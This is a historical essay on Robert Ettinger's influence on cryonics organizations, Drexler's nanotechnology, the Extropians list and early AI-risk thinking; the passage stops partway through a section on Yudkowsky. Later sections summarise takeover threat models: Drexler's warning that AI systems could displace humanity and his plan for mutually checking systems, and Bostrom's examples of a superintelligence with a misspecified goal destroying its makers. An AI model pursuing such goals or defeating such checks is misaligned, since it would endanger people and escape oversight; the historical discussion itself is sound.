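# Robert Ettinger's influence on cryonics organizations, the Extropians and early thinking about AI risk

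## What Ettinger argued about freezing, repair and superhuman successors

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. Practitioners also call it cryonic suspension or cryopreservation. Robert Ettinger (1918–2011), a physics teacher from Michigan, launched the movement with *The Prospect of Immortality*, which he printed privately in 1962 and Doubleday published in 1964. Evan Cooper, whom the website Biostasis counts as the first cryonicist, made a parallel proposal in 1962. SF Encyclopedia's *Cryonics* credits Karl Werner with coining the word "cryonics". In his second book, *Man into Superman* (1972), Ettinger wanted revived people to become transhuman, that is, beyond the present human form or in transition from it.

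People disagree about how much influence these two books had. Some trace a continuous line from Ettinger through the cryonics organization Alcor, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Max More's Extropy Institute, a group that promoted overcoming biological limits by technology, to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote early and influential warnings about superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Others think Ettinger gave this circle a community and a hope, but that its arguments about AI came from elsewhere. Choosing between these views depends on the evidence for each link. A link is direct if a later person cites Ettinger or testifies to his influence, and mediated if it passed through another author or an organization, with no evidence that the later person drew on Ettinger himself. Some evidence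 is hard to classify. Bostrom's *A short history of transhumanist thought* (2005), for instance, appeared in a reissue of *The Prospect of Immortality*. He evidently knew of the book by then, but this doesn't show where his earlier ideas about machines came from.

### From a magazine story to a movement

Jill Lepore's profile *The Iceman* reports that Ettinger dated his interest in immortality to 1931, when he was 12 and read "The Jameson Satellite" in the magazine *Amazing Stories*. In the story, a professor arranges for his corpse to be sent into orbit, where the cold preserves it for millions of years. After humanity dies out, alien mechanical men with organic brains find the corpse, repair its brain and install it in a mechanical body like their own. Ettinger concluded that people need not wait for aliens, since their own descendants might repair them.

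Ettinger expected scientists to take up the idea, but they did not. He suffered severe leg wounds in Germany during the Second World War. According to VICE, which tells the story partly as legend, he returned to the idea because of his graft surgery and his reading of the French biologist Jean Rostand on low temperatures. He first tried fiction, with *The penultimate trump* (1948), a story in *Startling Stories* about suspending people until medicine can restore them. In 1960 he mailed a summary a few pages long to about 200 people picked from *Who's Who in America*. Hardly anyone answered, so he wrote the book. The Book of the Month Club selected it, publishers brought it out in nine languages, and Ettinger explained freezing to Johnny Carson's television audience. He later founded the Cryonics Institute, where his body is now in cold storage with those of his mother and his two wives.

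### Storage now, repair later

Ettinger opened the book by promising an argument that a reader could follow by "joining one established fact to one reasonable assumption" (quoted in the essay *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*). The established fact is that decay is chemical change, which slows as temperature falls and practically stops when it is cold enough. Cryonics organizations now use liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C, and a body kept at that temperature will change little in three centuries.

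Ettinger assumed that if civilization endures, doctors should eventually be able to repair almost any damage to the human body, including old age and whatever else had caused the death. He expressly included damage from the freezing itself, which was crucial to his argument because it let him concede that ice crystals injure cells and that nobody in 1964 could freeze and revive a human being.

His argument also assumed that death is not a single irreversible moment. The Cryonics Society, an advocacy group, summarizes him as saying that death is usually gradual, so a body cooled soon enough after the heart stops may still contain most of what a later doctor would need. The publisher pointed out on the 1965 British jacket of Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* that many people who died of "incurable" diseases fifty or a hundred years earlier would have survived with the medicine of the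 1960s. If the line between the dying and the dead shifts as medicine improves, a doctor who pronounces a patient dead is reporting that present medicine cannot revive them.

The proposal therefore requires only storage in the present and leaves the difficult work to later generations, with no deadline. Waiting does the frozen patient no harm, so it matters little whether the repair technology takes fifty years or a thousand. The British publisher presented the case as a comparison between freezing and burial, and the Cryonics Society likens it to Pascal's wager. Let *p* be the probability of revival, *V* the value of the further life and *c* the cost of freezing and storage. Burial offers no chance of revival, so freezing is the better choice whenever *pV* > *c*. Someone who puts a very high value on centuries of youthful life can accept a very small *p*. Critics may fairly answer that a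 large enough *V* would justify buying almost any remedy, however unlikely it is to work, so the size of *p* still matters.

And *p* is the product of the chances that cooling preserves what makes the person, that the storage lasts, that the technology arrives, and that somebody then chooses to use it. Lepore reports the usual doubt among laboratory scientists about the first, which is that a thawed corpse would be mush and that even perfect repair of its cells would yield, at best, a cadaver. This partly misses Ettinger's argument, because he did not propose to thaw anyone with the methods of his day, and he regarded a cadaver as a patient beyond present help. The more damaging objection is that freezing may destroy the arrangement in the brain that held a person's memories. A future surgeon can rebuild a broken structure only if enough remains to show what it was like before, so no amount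 of later skill could restore memories lost this way. According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, Ettinger thought the damage from simple freezing was probably recoverable, and he devoted a section to the persistence of memory after freezing.

In practice, storage was the weak point. Ettinger expected institutions to form quickly, perhaps with freezing as the standard end-of-life care within five years, but they did not, and amateurs filled the gap. Robert Nelson, a television repairman whom the book had inspired, ran the Cryonics Society of California and took part in the first human freezing, that of James Bedford in January 1967. He later ran out of money for liquid nitrogen, and several of the bodies in his care thawed and decomposed. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1964) had already noticed the problem with the last chance, listing "who will raise who from the dead" among the unsettled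 questions. The same reviewer wondered whether the scheme was "hoax or hokum" but still found it ingenious.

### Surgeon-machines and computers that think

In a passage that Asterisk quotes, Ettinger wrote that it was "not inconceivable" that "huge surgeon-machines, working 24 hours a day for decades or even centuries" would restore frozen brains cell by cell, and in critical areas molecule by molecule. He didn't explain in the passage how a huge machine could take hold of a single molecule. But he added to his argument the idea that a repair far too long and too fine for any human surgeon might still be possible for a machine that could work without stopping.

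Ettinger, a physics teacher writing in the early 1960s, also expected machines to take over mental work. In a passage that VICE quotes, he argued that machines replaced the muscles of people and animals in the first Industrial Revolution, and that the second, then barely beginning, "rests on the replacement of human brains by machines". Computers could already solve problems, he wrote, and he expected that sooner or later they would "really think".

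The surgeon-machines are plainly servants, and Ettinger even has them work "tenderly". He presents the thinking computers as a new kind of labour, and the layout of the book fits that reading. The table of contents in *Robert Ettinger* (2023) lists "The Solid Gold Computer" as the first section of the chapter on economics, directly before one on how rich people can get. But a later chapter, on manners and morals, has a section on "The Question of Non-human Intelligent Entities", close to his discussions of the Golden Rule and family life. He evidently saw that minds of another kind would raise questions of conduct. Such questions arise more about partners or rivals than about tools, though a heading is weak evidence that he saw these minds as either. Ettinger doesn't warn, in the surgeon-machine passage or the forecast about computers, that such machines might escape human control. The forecast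 also stops at machines that think, and doesn't consider what would follow if they thought better than people and then designed their own successors.

Ettinger predicted thinking computers, but in the same book he wrote of the coming Golden Age that "the key difference will be in people". He expected the frozen to return "enlarged and improved" as well as cured, and he titled one section "You, Better than New". The book also had a eugenic strain, according to VICE, including a proposal that people born with cerebral palsy could simply stay frozen.

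### *Man into Superman*

Eight years later Ettinger devoted a book, *Man Into Superman*, to that theme. The Cryonics Institute's notice for it lists four services that frozen patients may expect, "revival, repair, rejuvenation, and improvement", and the book is about the fourth. Ettinger started from the claim that human beings are badly designed. He called man an accident, and the human psyche as much as the body a "patchwork of makeshift adaptive compromises". Evolution had assembled people from whatever helped their ancestors survive, so nobody should expect the result to be good, and he concluded that "we must remake ourselves".

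The remaking of humans would start with the body. Winston Duke, reviewing *Man Into Superman* for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, described Ettinger's method as a survey of the animal kingdom. Bears hibernate, camels go weeks without water, bats navigate by a form of radar, and a human could have as many of these abilities as he dared to want. Duke thought the book emphasized prostheses and merging bodies with machines more than cloning. The reviewer for *Kirkus Reviews* stressed genetic engineering. He or she listed a bloodhound's nose, an eagle's eyes and a coat of hair tougher than armour, and gleefully described the sexual equipment at length.

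Ettinger wanted to change the mind for a different reason. He held that human instincts, emotions and motives are "not only accidental but mutually inconsistent", a sort of inborn madness that people could engineer away. He also praised the novelist A. E. van Vogt, who had written about minds that go beyond the two-valued logic of true and false. Duke disliked this part and thought the talk of inborn madness resembled the doctrine of original sin.

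Duke also objected to a passage in which Ettinger imagined "our transfigured selves as beings of 'pure mind'" moving through the cosmos. He took Ettinger to believe that a personality could be stored electronically or leave its body altogether, and he called this dualism, the doctrine that mind can exist apart from matter. Storing a personality electronically is close to what later writers call uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. The charge of dualism is weak against uploading, because a mind on a computer would still depend on matter, as a tune on a record depends on the groove. A better objection is that the computer might hold only a copy, while the original person stays dead. Ettinger himself later criticized uploading.

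Ettinger defended self-interest in ethics, and Duke approved of his remarks on "the illusions of altruists" and the merits of being selfish. Ettinger had already explained in *The Prospect of Immortality* that selfish people with very long lives might behave well because they would keep meeting one another. All business would become "repeat" business, he wrote, with "no more one-shots". A simple calculation supports this up to a point. Suppose that cheating someone brings a single gain *g*, that the victim retaliates at every later meeting and causes the cheat a loss *L* each time, and that after each meeting the chance of another is *d*. The expected number of later meetings is *d*/(1 − *d*), so the cheat expects to lose more than he gains when *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*) is greater than *g*. With an even chance of meeting again, he can expect one act of retaliation. With a 99 per cent chance, he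 can expect 99. But the victim must be able to retaliate, and people who redesign themselves at different speeds may become too unequal for that. Ettinger had also predicted the extinction of "the man of principle", and Duke complained that he had confused principle with loyalty to a cause or a group. Duke still called the book noteworthy and joined the call for research toward a "homo superior".

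The Kirkus reviewer was less patient, and suspected that Ettinger was either joking or "nuts about cold turkey". But the reviewer was right to call the proposed transformations "as quixotic as they are anthropocentric". Ettinger's superman is a person who has been frozen and revived with better senses, a saner mind and no need to age, and a reader who signs up in time may become that person. Neither reviewer mentions a superhuman machine among humanity's successors. They describe machinery only as part of the improved body, and report that engineers would design insect-sized creatures called "tidy bees" to do all the work.

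## The case for direct influence on Alcor, Drexler and Max More

### The readers who founded Alcor

Anyone who wanted to become Ettinger's superman needed an organization to freeze and store them, and almost none existed when Doubleday published *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1964. Two of his readers, Linda McClintock and Fred Chamberlain, went on to found Alcor. Perry's *Alcor’s First Half Century*, a history written from inside the organization, quotes both on what brought them to cryonics. McClintock admired Ayn Rand's philosophy but complained that "it didn't offer you any kind of immortality". Her brother sent her Ettinger's book in early 1969, and she recalled that she put it down, telephoned Robert Nelson and immediately joined his Cryonics Society of California. Chamberlain, an engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had read the book around 1965 and joined the same society,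 where the two met in February 1970.

Both links are direct, but Ettinger gave the Chamberlains a plan more than a motive. Fred traced his interest in longer life to watching his grandmother weaken and die when he was a child. According to Perry's *An Institutional History of Alcor*, the couple wrote in 1998 that Alcor might never have existed without Fred's father, a stroke victim whom they called its "reason for being".

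Alcor began as a team within Nelson's society. Nelson suggested a group that could reach a dying member at any hour, and in October 1970 Fred announced that it would be named after Alcor, a faint star in the Big Dipper that people had long used to test their eyesight. According to Fred, Nelson then obstructed every attempt to organize it. The Chamberlains started a company called Manrise in March 1971 and soon cut their ties with the society. On 23 February 1972 they incorporated the Alcor Society for Solid State Hypothermia in California. As a non-profit, Alcor could accept a corpse as an anatomical donation, while Manrise would sell the freezing and storage. Alcor had only five members for about its first two years. In July 1976 Fred's father became its first patient. The team preserved only his head, which cost less.

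It's less certain that all this depended on Ettinger. In the memorial issue of *Cryonics* that Alcor published after his death (Alcor 2011), the writer Charles Platt called cryonics a concept that was "ready to happen". British scientists had wondered in the 1950s whether a whole animal could survive freezing, and Evan Cooper had reached Ettinger's idea independently. Cooper also organized sooner. His Life Extension Society grew out of a fifteen-person meeting in Washington in December 1963, where Ettinger led the afternoon session. Sources disagree about when organized cryonics began. Perry treats the founding of the Cryonics Society of New York in 1965 as the milestone, because its members meant to carry out Ettinger's proposal, but elsewhere he names Cooper's society as the first to promote cryonics. Cooper dropped out after a few years, while Ettinger continued for almost half a century.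 Platt thought Ettinger's achievement was to popularize the idea, encourage the first freezings and persist.

In 1995 Ettinger listed the people who had read his book and responded at once. The list includes Curtis Henderson and Saul Kent, whose trip across the country in 1966 led to the California society that the Chamberlains later joined. It also includes Mike Darwin, who was 12 at the time and became Alcor's president in 1982. An author's list of his own followers is weaker evidence than their testimony, and Ettinger marked a couple of names as guesses. Even so, readers of his book evidently held many of the important posts in early cryonics.

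Ettinger founded his own organization, the Cryonics Institute, in 1976. He and the Chamberlains had the same aim but disagreed about how much cryonicists had to prove at the time. In a 1971 editorial, Fred Chamberlain looked for a position between freezing everyone immediately and waiting until somebody had demonstrated revival. He proposed freezing whole organisms, thawing small samples from them, and improving the method until every important type of cell survived. He argued that nobody could then call any cell in the body fundamentally dead, and that the remaining work would be mostly technological development. Alcor accordingly trained rescue teams, issued bracelets with emergency instructions and planned a laboratory.

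Ettinger was more relaxed and, by Platt's account, considered cryobiologists' worries irrelevant because future science could fix almost anything. For his own death, Platt reported, he relied on a nearby undertaker, an injection against clotting, chest compressions and ice. In the mid-1990s Platt had criticized the Cryonics Institute for cooling patients in a way that seemed to encourage ice to form, and it later adopted faster cooling. The Institute was also cheaper. In 2003 Ettinger said that at least $20,000 was invested for each patient's care, while in 2011 Alcor set aside $110,000 for a whole body and $25,000 for a head. In 2011 Alcor had just under 1,000 members, and the Cryonics Institute had more than 100 patients.

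### Drexler's cell repair machines

Neither Ettinger nor the Chamberlains could say how anyone would repair a cell damaged by freezing. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed using molecular nanotechnology, machines that build and repair things molecule by molecule. His main evidence was that every living cell already contains such machines, called ribosomes, which assemble proteins by following instructions on a strand of RNA. Drexler argued that engineers would learn to design proteins that fold predictably, use them to build tougher machines, and eventually build "assemblers", which would hold reactive molecules in position and join them into almost any stable pattern. Assemblers could also copy themselves, which would make them cheap.

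A cell repair machine also needs a computer. A growing cell follows its internal programme and needn't recognize anything complicated, but a repair device has to identify what has gone wrong. In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, a talk to cryonicists at Lake Tahoe, Drexler (1985) estimated how small the computer could be. The wires on a chip of that time were about three microns wide. A mechanical computer could send its signals along rods of carbon atoms about three ångströms thick, which is 10⁴ times thinner, so the same device would have about 10¹² times less volume. A processor like the one in an Apple Macintosh would then fit into less than a thousandth of a cubic micron, and roughly a million of them would fit into a human cell. Memory would also take little space. At his figure of 0.02 cubic nanometres per bit of molecular tape, one cubic micron holds 50 billion bits,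 and a human genome of three billion letters needs only about six billion.

With such a computer in the cell, the repair becomes a long series of simple steps. A device moves along a protein chain, reads its amino acids by touch and sends the sequence to the computer. The computer identifies the protein, looks up its normal form and directs tools to replace the parts that don't match. In the revival that Drexler describes in *Engines*, machines start work while the patient is still in liquid nitrogen. They clear the blood vessels and fasten the cell's molecules to a temporary scaffold to hold them in place as the patient warms up. They repair the cells after warming and restart the heart near the end. Ettinger had imagined huge surgeon-machines that would work on a brain for decades or centuries, while Drexler proposed machines that would work inside the cells and explained why they would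 fit there.

Repair machines also changed what cryonicists had to preserve. Cryonicists had tried to keep cells able to function, which Drexler thought understandable but misleading, because the public saw thawed animals fail to revive and concluded that freezing was pointless. If machines can rebuild a cell, it doesn't have to work when it thaws, but its structure must still show how it was before. Fred Chamberlain's test of viability was therefore stricter than necessary, and Ettinger's indifference to freezing damage looked more reasonable.

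But cryonics looked reasonable only if the structure of the brain survived. Drexler wrote in his notes that ice crystals may push cell structures aside by a few millionths of a metre, but that this probably causes no confusion about where they had been. He cited no experiment for this, and that distance is more than the width of a typical synapse. He did consult two MIT professors, the biochemist Gene Brown and the neuroanatomist Walle Nauta. Brown agreed that molecular machines could eventually repair cross-linked proteins, and Nauta agreed that long-term memory changes the number and distribution of proteins in nerve cells. Neither man was endorsing cryonics, because Drexler had left medicine out of both conversations to avoid an emotional reaction.

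### What Drexler took from Ettinger

In his chapter on what he calls biostasis, Drexler credits Ettinger generously. He summarizes the 1962 proposal, says the book "gave rise to the cryonics movement", and concludes that Ettinger had "apparently identified a workable approach". In the notes he quotes the passage about surgeon-machines and cites *Man into Superman* for an abstract by Jerome White, who had proposed in 1969 that artificial viruses might direct the repair of neurons. Darwin and another cryonicist, Thomas Donaldson, had published further repair schemes before 1982. Drexler's citations show that he knew and used Ettinger's books, and in that sense the link is direct.

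But they don't show that he got the idea of cell repair there, and his own testimony suggests otherwise. Drexler told the audience at Lake Tahoe that he had looked into cryonics at college, after reading science fiction, and decided that its advocates were "probably a bunch of crazies". Years later, while studying what molecular machines could do, he realized that they might repair cells and even frozen tissue. He fetched *The Prospect of Immortality* from the MIT library only after that, and was surprised to find that Ettinger had already foreseen molecule-by-molecule repair, though without the numbers or a way to develop the technology. He gives the same order of events in the notes to *Engines*. Drexler had little reason to play down Ettinger's influence in front of cryonicists, so the account is credible.

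One can still argue for a continuous line from Ettinger to Drexler. Drexler knew about frozen patients before he had any means of repairing them, and he knew because of the movement Ettinger had started. An engineer who had never heard of cryonics might have designed the same machines without thinking of using them on a frozen brain. Ettinger therefore probably influenced what Drexler thought molecular machines were good for, though his influence on the theory behind them looks negligible.

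Drexler also influenced cryonicists in turn. He advised them to stop asking strangers whether they wanted to live forever and to let interest in nanotechnology lead people to cryonics. He had seen this happen in a study group at MIT, whose members, he said, joined to discuss computers and spacecraft and became convinced immortalists. Drexler thought his ideas had prompted Ettinger to coin "morphostasis", a word for any method that holds a body's molecules in place. In 1986 Drexler and his wife Chris Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto to discuss the consequences of nanotechnology, and MIT Technology Review reports that about 150 people attended its first meeting in 1989. *Engines* became part of the cryonics canon, and the reading list in Cryonics Archive's *Online Books* includes it along with Ettinger's first book.

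### Thinking machines in *Engines of Creation*

Drexler believed the technology that could revive frozen patients could also kill everyone alive. Assemblers that copied themselves without limit might outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a danger his circle called the "gray goo problem". He also considered advanced AI a basic threat to life on Earth.

Drexler expected AI to matter most in engineering. He argued that a machine that designs things doesn't have to converse like a human being, and may be easier to build than one that does. His favourite example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford that could revise its own rules of thumb. In 1981 Lenat entered a national war-game tournament with a fleet that he and the program had designed together. The other players laughed at the fleet, but it beat them, and the same thing happened the next year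 under changed rules. Drexler thought that even if programmers never learned to write a general intelligence, engineers could copy the neural structure of a brain into faster hardware without understanding it. He saw no acceptable way to stop such work, because only an immensely powerful world state could do so.

Drexler warned that AI systems, depending on "their natures and their goals", might gain enough knowledge and power to displace humanity. Systems able to build better ones would bring an "explosion of capability" with effects that are hard to foresee. He also saw a danger from governments, which have needed people as workers and soldiers but could discard them if they had intelligent robots.

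Drexler's remedy was to build reliable systems from many independent parts. He imagined a bridge that needs five cables. With six, it lasts about ten years, and with ten, it lasts millions of years, because several cables would have to snap on the same day. He hoped that AI systems of different designs would check one another, and that some of their parts would reject unethical plans as a conscience does. He concluded that people could make AI trustworthy, "at least by human standards". He acknowledged that redundancy works only when the parts fail independently. Ten AI systems with the same mistaken goal could all fail together.

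Ettinger does not appear in the notes to the chapter on these dangers, where Drexler cites Lenat, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and other computer scientists. Drexler did, however, connect cryonics with the timing of dangerous technology. He told the cryonicists that in 1982 he had kept quiet about the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can position a needle to within a fraction of an atom's width, because it might be a shortcut to such a technology. He said that people who understood what was coming could already save their lives by signing up with a cryonics society, so he preferred the technology to arrive later, when the world was better prepared. Ettinger had argued that a frozen patient can wait as long as necessary, and Drexler concluded further that a cryonicist has less reason to hurry. This is the best evidence that Ettinger's hope affected early thinking about technological danger,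 though it is a single remark and concerns nanotechnology rather than AI.

### Max More and the Extropy Institute

Max More was a cryonicist before he was an Extropian. In Alcor's memorial issue, he recalled joining Alcor in 1986 as its 67th member, when it had preserved only six patients. By 2011 he was its chief executive. In 1988 he and Tom W. Bell, who coined the word "extropy", published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. More writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013) that the Principles of Extropy first appeared in 1990, as did his essay setting out transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits. The Extropy Institute started its email list in 1991 and its conferences in 1994. Accounts of when the movement began differ depending on which event they count, and More himself dates the Institute's activities from the late 1980s.

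More gives Ettinger a prominent place in his history of transhumanism. He says that champions of life extension were central to the movement, and counts Ettinger among those who saw that the same technology could change people in other ways. He also notes that Ettinger "explicitly used the term 'transhuman'" in 1972. More clearly acknowledges that Ettinger had these ideas early, but doesn't say that Ettinger's books led him to his own philosophy. He names many other forerunners, from Renaissance philosophers to F. M. Esfandiary, and singles out Drexler's nanotechnology as especially influential.

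Some of the Principles resemble passages in Ettinger. Under Intelligent Technology, More tells people to overcome "harmful, confining qualities derived from our biological heritage", and Ettinger had called human nature a patchwork of makeshift compromises that people must remake. Under Perpetual Progress, More calls for an open-ended lifespan and the removal of biological and psychological limits, which is close to Ettinger's promise that frozen patients would return improved as well as cured. However, More quotes the 2003 version of the Principles, and the resemblance would be better evidence of influence if it appeared in the 1990 wording.

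The Extropians' politics probably owed more to Alcor than to Ettinger. Both Chamberlains were libertarians, and Perry reports that they recruited mainly among libertarians from 1972 to 1976. More's principle of Open Society, which favours decentralized power and "bargaining over battling", would have suited these members. Ettinger had also praised self-interest, but in 2003 he advised Cryonics Institute members to leave their money to a common fund for everyone's revival, and he dismissed the complaint that this "smacks of communism". More would have met libertarian cryonicists at Alcor whether or not he had read *Man into Superman*.

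Some members clearly began with Ettinger's second book. Mark Plus bought it in a Tulsa drugstore in 1974, at age 14, and signed up with Alcor in 1990. When they met in 1994, Plus told Ettinger that he deserved more credit for anticipating the transhumanists, which suggests that transhumanists at the time gave him little.

Ettinger and More came to disagree sharply about whether a computer could hold a person. More writes that most transhumanists are functionalists, who think a mental state is defined by what it does, so any system that does the same things has the same mind. Ettinger called himself one of "the radicals in the expectations for AI" but denied that intelligence implied consciousness. He pointed out that a paper tape with a simple mechanism for marking it could, in theory, give every answer a particular person would give, and he thought it absurd to call the tape conscious. A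 functionalist can reply that the mind would belong to the whole process, not the paper, and that nobody has good intuitions about a tape that long.

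## The case for a line from the Extropians list to Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Ettinger and More disagreed about whether a computer could hold a person, and the Extropians spent much of the 1990s arguing about the implications of that question, mainly on the Extropians list, an email discussion that More's institute started in 1991. One archive holds about 130,000 messages written by roughly 2,000 people over eight years. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part, as did the economist Robin Hanson, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the programmer Hal Finney. In *Extropia's Children Redux*, Evans (2023) traces cryptocurrency, the effective altruism movement and today's debate about AI risk back to the list. If Evans is right, a connection between Ettinger and the list would also connect him to AI risk, at least through other people.

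### From frozen heads to superintelligence

The Observer (1995) described the Extropians' interests as a mixture of Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, complexity theory, science fiction, cryonics and nanotechnology. Their own vocabulary included "cryocrastination", the habit of putting off signing up for cryonics. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes a single programme that includes both machines that would make the human race obsolete and the transfer of human personalities into better hardware.

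Cryonicists had a reason to discuss superintelligence that most people in the 1990s lacked. A cryonicist who doubts that anyone can repair a frozen brain may hope for uploading instead. An uploaded mind would think faster on a faster computer, and a person who thinks a thousand times faster than everyone else is already a modest kind of superintelligence. But cryonicists could have followed this reasoning without reading Ettinger, who disliked uploading.

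Some members came to the list from elsewhere. Hanson met Drexler in California in 1984, saw an early draft of *Engines of Creation*, and joined the list at its launch with many others from Project Xanadu, an early hypertext project. He later worked in AI research before turning to economics.

### The 1998 debate about the singularity

Hanson's *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) preserves one of the list's arguments in detail. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had predicted a "singularity", a point at which superhuman intelligence would make the future hard for humans to foresee. Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and the argument then moved to the list for two weeks in September.

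Finney first questioned whether superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to insects. He wrote that a butterfly understands nothing about human society, but it avoids large animals and so correctly predicts that humans might catch it. Lice and cockroaches predict human behavior even better. People might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without trying to predict the rest.

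Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress accelerates when the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth. Finney replied that computers might still be too weak to matter, and that this could change once their total power was thousands or millions of times humanity's. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at the same rate, output would double about every two years. That is extremely fast by human standards, but he doubted it was as fast as Vinge had in mind.

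Yudkowsky described a more dramatic model in *Staring into the Singularity*, which he wrote in 1996 at the age of 17. In it, computers as intelligent as their designers take over designing computers and double their own speed in two years. The next doubling also takes them two years of thinking, but they now think twice as fast, so only one year passes outside. The one after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, their speed becomes infinite after four years.

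Hanson objected that this makes progress depend on research effort in a way that nobody had observed. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computers improved, and he didn't expect twice as many computer researchers to halve the time computers took to double in speed. The outcome of Yudkowsky's model depends heavily on how strongly research speed affects progress. If the model is extended so that computers of speed *S* need 2/*S*ᵃ years to double their speed, the total time to infinite speed is 2/(1 − 2⁻ᵃ) years. This gives four years when *a* is 1, as Yudkowsky assumed, and about 30 years when *a* is 0.1. When *a* is 0, every doubling takes two years and speed never becomes infinite. Hanson's examples suggest a low value, but they concern more researchers, while Yudkowsky was writing about faster ones, who don't have to coordinate with as many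 people. But each doubling may also be harder than the last. If each takes twice as much thought as the one before, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed.

Damien Sullivan, another member, noted that engineers were already using chips to design better chips, and that this feedback had produced steady exponential growth. He saw no reason to expect the next step to be explosive.

Yudkowsky conceded that his four-year scenario illustrated positive feedback and didn't describe a plausible future. He also thought it too cautious, because it left out nanotechnology and improvements in the quality of thought. He wrote that with a computer as powerful as a brain and a "Manhattan Project" to help him, he could probably build a superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He believed in the singularity "Because I,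 personally, think I can do it," which gave Hanson nothing to check.

In his own reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for some years, and that its consequences would be harder to understand than those of earlier advances. He thought a "very hard takeoff" was the most likely outcome. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage complicated software. He added that uploading got around most people's arguments that superhuman intelligence was impossible, though faster copies of human minds would be only weakly superhuman. Hanson was disappointed and gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

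The posts that Hanson selected are good evidence that this community argued about the intelligence explosion years before most academics did, but they offer little evidence of Ettinger's influence. None mentions him or cryonics, and immortality comes up only in Vinge's aside about uploads. The posts also contain little about danger. Mitchell Porter joked that a superintelligence would not uplift humans and might or might not leave them alone, but nobody in the selection examined what would determine whether it did.

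### Bostrom's turn to existential risk

Bostrom joined the list in 1995 and learned there about cryonics, uploading and AI, though his first degree, from Gothenburg, had already included artificial intelligence along with philosophy, mathematics and logic. According to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), he spent what little spare time he had as a student emailing and meeting other transhumanists. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was meant to be more academically respectable than the list. The founders of the rival styles of transhumanism still cooperated. The document reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Transhumanist FAQ* credits More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and many others, and names an article by Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, as the inspiration for its section on cryonics.

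The same year, Bostrom published *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, arguing that superhuman AI could plausibly arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying about 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and five bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a lower estimate, 10¹⁴, based on the retina. If computers kept improving at the usual rate, they would reach the lower figure in the 2000s and the higher one by about 2024. He suggested that programmers could create the software by studying how the brain learns and copying its methods. The paper is mostly a forecast, and its evidence comes from neuroscience and computer hardware.

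Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. One of his examples is a badly programmed superintelligence. Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. It does this without malice, because its makers gave it a goal that leaves out everything else they care about. A year later Bostrom described a machine that fills the world with paperclip factories, which Ough calls his most famous thought experiment. The idea may have begun in conversation, since both Sandberg and Yudkowsky have said they might have come up with it.

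The second half of Bostrom's definition is the best conceptual argument for a line back to Ettinger. People usually measure catastrophes by deaths, but Bostrom also counted a future in which humanity survives comfortably but never develops into something greater, which he classed as a "crunch". That is a catastrophe only to someone who already hopes for a posthuman future. Ettinger had expressed that hope in *Man into Superman*, and the Extropians shared it. The link is indirect, however, and Bostrom could have learned this hope from any of them.

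Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and others from the Extropian community joined him there. Sandberg was among his first researchers and Drexler came later, and both stayed until the university closed the institute in 2024. Bostrom also wrote a paper with Yudkowsky. Their shared membership and work are strong evidence of a link from the Extropians to academic research on AI risk.

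### How Yudkowsky came to fear AI

In an autobiographical essay, *Eliezer, the Person*, Yudkowsky reported that at 11 he read Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), a light-hearted book about scientific visionaries, and that it introduced him to technologies such as AI and nanotechnology. Regis wrote about Drexler, Moravec and Merkle, and also about Saul Kent, an early reader of *The Prospect of Immortality*. This is probably the shortest documented path from Ettinger to Yudkowsky, but it is indirect, running through both Kent and Regis. Yudkowsky could have read about one of Ettinger's followers in a book about many people without taking any ideas from Ettinger.

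Yudkowsky names other books as more important. In his essay *Raised in Technophilia*, he says that when he was nine he read a book that became a major influence, *A Step Farther Out* by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle. Pournelle taught him that scientists and engineers had made life better while frightened people tried to stop them. He traced his belief in the singularity to a page of Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers*. *Raised in Technophilia* mentions neither Ettinger nor Regis.

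Yudkowsky joined the Extropians list as a teenager and soon grew impatient with it. In November 1996, other members discussed writing to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*, but none of them did, so Yudkowsky wrote the letter himself (Yudkowsky 1996, *Nanotechnology*). He told the recipient that nanotechnology mattered less than the "far more powerful intelligence enhancement technologies" to come.

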